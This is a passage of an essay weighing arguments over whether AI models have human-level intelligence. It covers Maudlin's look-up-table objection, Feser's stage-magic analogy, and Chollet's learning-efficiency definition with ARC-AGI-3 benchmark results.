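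For economic evidence, they cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This evidence was weak from the start, because it is a forecast and because firms can be slow to use a capable system.

Other criticisms have held up better. People still choose most of the problems and check much of the work. As Mowshowitz describes, GPT-6.2 Astra also tends to misjudge what users want, which is a failure of the flexibility Quattrociocchi and colleagues have in mind.

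Chen and colleagues' own evidence is also out of date. Since they wrote, models have arguably reached the superhuman level, at least in mathematics, so their argument now has more support than when they made it.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the argument's definition of intelligence is wrong. In comments on Daily Nous, he describes a table that lists every way a conversation could have gone up to a given point, with a sensible reply to each. A machine that only looked up these replies would pass any typed test, but Maudlin says people would call its programmers intelligent, not the machine.

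Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the table only has to be conceivable to show that something could give good answers without being intelligent. He is right that this refutes anyone who *defines* intelligence as giving good answers.

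But Chen and colleagues can give up the definition and keep the inference, since behaviour can be evidence of intelligence without being identical to it. Functionalism also never implied that the table is intelligent, because the table has no states between input and output that combine information, draw consequences or revise a plan. A language model can't work like the table. Even a trillion stored numbers are far too few to hold a reply to every conversation, so the model has to compute its answers somehow. Maudlin concludes that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but his argument assumes the disputed claim that language models are unintelligent.

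The table gives clever answers because clever people wrote them in, but nobody could have written in the answers to the hundreds of open problems that OpenAI's model settled in October, because nobody knew them. People chose the problems and earlier mathematicians supplied methods, but the programmers' intelligence can't explain those proofs in the way it explains the table's answers.

Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. He says that any inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how a thing came about. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if you learn that many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples. Engineers built language models by training them on human writing, so humanlike writing from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same writing from a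 person.

Probability theory supports him, as an invented example shows. Half the students in a class understand the subject. Those who do will solve a certain problem 90% of the time, and those who don't will solve it 1% of the time. A student who solves it then has a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

of understanding the subject. Now give everyone a phone, with which students who understand nothing solve the problem 60% of the time. The same correct answer lowers the figure to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. It isn't prejudice to ask who had a phone.

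But the argument is weaker when nobody has ever solved the problem. There is then no answer for the phone to find, so a correct solution is strong evidence again. How a model came about should make us doubt its essay on *Hamlet* much more than its proof of an open conjecture. Maudlin wouldn't accept this as enough. When another reader asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he said no and pointed back to the table. He would more readily believe that a silicon alien was intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

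### Stage magic

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further and denies that evidence can settle the question. He first argues that Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence has three faults. It is circular, because it explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, which we would ordinarily explain as tasks that need intelligence. It is too broad, because an imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. It also lists the effects of intelligence instead of its nature, like defining water as clear and liquid at room temperature rather than as H<sub>2</sub>O. Feser defines intelligence as the power to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and he treats doing mathematics or science as an effect of that power.

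Gold is an awkward example for him, though, because people told it from pyrite for thousands of years before anyone knew about atoms. They started from agreed samples and tested other things against them. Chen and colleagues use human beings as their agreed sample. But chemistry eventually explained what all gold has in common, and no theory does that for intelligence, which weakens their position. One of them, Leon Bergen, admits in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

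Feser's main argument is an analogy with stage magic. However astonishing a trick is, we know it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. He thinks computing likewise can't produce real thought, because a program responds to the physical form of a word like "love" and never to its meaning. Form and meaning usually go together, so the output looks like thought. Developers can correct the program's mistakes, but in his view this only improves the illusion.

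A functionalist will answer that a nerve cell doesn't respond to meanings either, only to chemicals and voltages. If a system made of such cells can grasp the meaning of "love", then a system can grasp a meaning that its parts don't. Feser can reply that human thought isn't wholly physical, a view he defends elsewhere, but then the argument is no longer about AI.

Whether the analogy holds also depends on the activity being simulated. Simulating addition gives the actual sum, although simulating a storm produces no rain. Similarly, a computer-checked proof is a real proof whether a person or a machine wrote it. Feser could grant this and still say that the machine doesn't understand its proof.

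A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is anything a computer will never do because it lacks real intelligence. Feser's post doesn't name any such task. He is making a claim about what intelligence is and doesn't present it as a forecast, though a functionalist would see the omission as a defect.

### Intelligence as learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, gives another reason not to measure intelligence by achievement. He argues that with enough practice, a system can become good at any given task and still be unable to learn the next one. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, which runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

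By this definition, a test has to be unfamiliar. The games in ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) use no language and require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The revised human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and a model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that.

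In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong in May. Models noticed what individual buttons did but couldn't work out how the game worked, and they mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a puzzle about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on a paddle and ball that weren't there.

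By September, GPT-6 Astra was working out each game's rules and recording them in a compact notation it had devised, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table also includes July scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and December scores from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
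|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The memory features also preserve its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's near-perfect score to those features. But people don't forget their train of thought after every move, so the scores with memory features are arguably the fairer comparison with people. Chollet accepts such features if they are available to every customer and the developer didn't build them for the test. ARC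 Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage without them.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of its games means that at least two people solved each one. It tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and gave each person one attempt at a game. On the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, so a member of the public will probably fail a given game. GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but says it no longer does on this test.

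A system can be efficient in moves and still be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The benchmark has 135 games.

Progress on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without training, has been almost as fast. Faisal reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny next to a leading language model, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public puzzles. This suggests that a system can become fairly good at these puzzles without being good at much else. By Chollet's own reasoning, a high score on one kind of puzzle can't be enough to show general intelligence.

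ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. This isn't a new standard, since it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Semafor reports that Chollet told Fast Company a rapid rise in scores would be real progress. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether models can come up with new ideas. But AGI here means being able to acquire "any skill a human can," which covers an unlimited number of skills. No finite number of successes can show that a system meets this definition, however good the tests are, though a failure can show that it doesn't.

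It is also unclear when to start counting. ARC-AGI-3 counts from the first move, but by then a model has trained on far more text than anyone could read. Elisa Freschi, on Daily Nous, argues that a child who learns a language from so much less must be doing something different in kind. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both now had to learn a new game, most of us would bet on the faster learner. Chollet wants to measure that ability to learn quickly.

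### Is anybody general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects general intelligence as a goal. Like *The Relativity of AGI*, it denies that human cognition is general, so matching people wouldn't make a machine general. It proposes judging AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, and aiming to exceed people at the tasks that matter.

This is close to Chollet's view but drops his reference to the range of skills people have. It also fits the uneven abilities of actual models. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Schneider doubts that AI must progress in a straight line from narrow ability to human-level generality to superintelligence. If she is right, there may be no single point at which models reach the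 human level, because they will pass it in one field years before they reach it in another.

Ranking systems by how quickly they adapt can give a different order from ranking them by achievement. Suppose one system does 70% of a firm's tasks correctly and never improves. Another starts at 40% but halves its remaining errors with every ten corrected examples, so it reaches 70% after ten examples, 85% after twenty and 92.5% after thirty. The first system does better on the day of purchase, but the second is the better purchase for anyone with more than ten examples to give it. Most evaluations in use measure only first-day performance, which would lead such a buyer to choose the wrong system.

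However, the proposal still requires someone to choose the tasks. A system can adapt quickly to new programming languages but slowly to new colleagues, and someone has to decide how much each counts. People would probably choose tasks that matter to people, which brings back the human standard that the proposal was meant to avoid.

### Facts and definitions

Test results could settle only some of these disputes. If a model did well on every test anyone could devise, including tests in conditions its developers never foresaw, Chollet would have no reason left to withhold the word "intelligent", and Quattrociocchi and colleagues would lose their evidence that models are brittle. Maudlin would still want to know how the model worked, and Feser would call it an excellent simulation. No result could settle Feser's remaining disagreement with Chen and colleagues, because they mean different things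 by "intelligence".

Three of the disagreements are factual: whether a skill transfers to a new field, whether a model can learn from a few examples, and whether its performance survives small changes. Evidence could settle them, provided that both sides say beforehand what would count. So far the evidence is mixed. Training on coding and mathematics has carried over only partly to work that is harder to score. Models now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but Fable 5.1 couldn't pick up Epoch AI's graphic style from many examples. Most models cope with broken tools, but many do worse when someone rewords a request.

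A client can ignore the argument over the word "intelligence", because her contract is good or bad whether or not the model understood what it wrote. But her next job will differ from the last, so she needs to know whether the model's skill will transfer. Maudlin's advice to consider how a thing came about can help her judge that. If developers trained a model mainly on problems that a computer can mark, success on such problems is a poor reason to trust it with a task that nobody can judge until its consequences are known.
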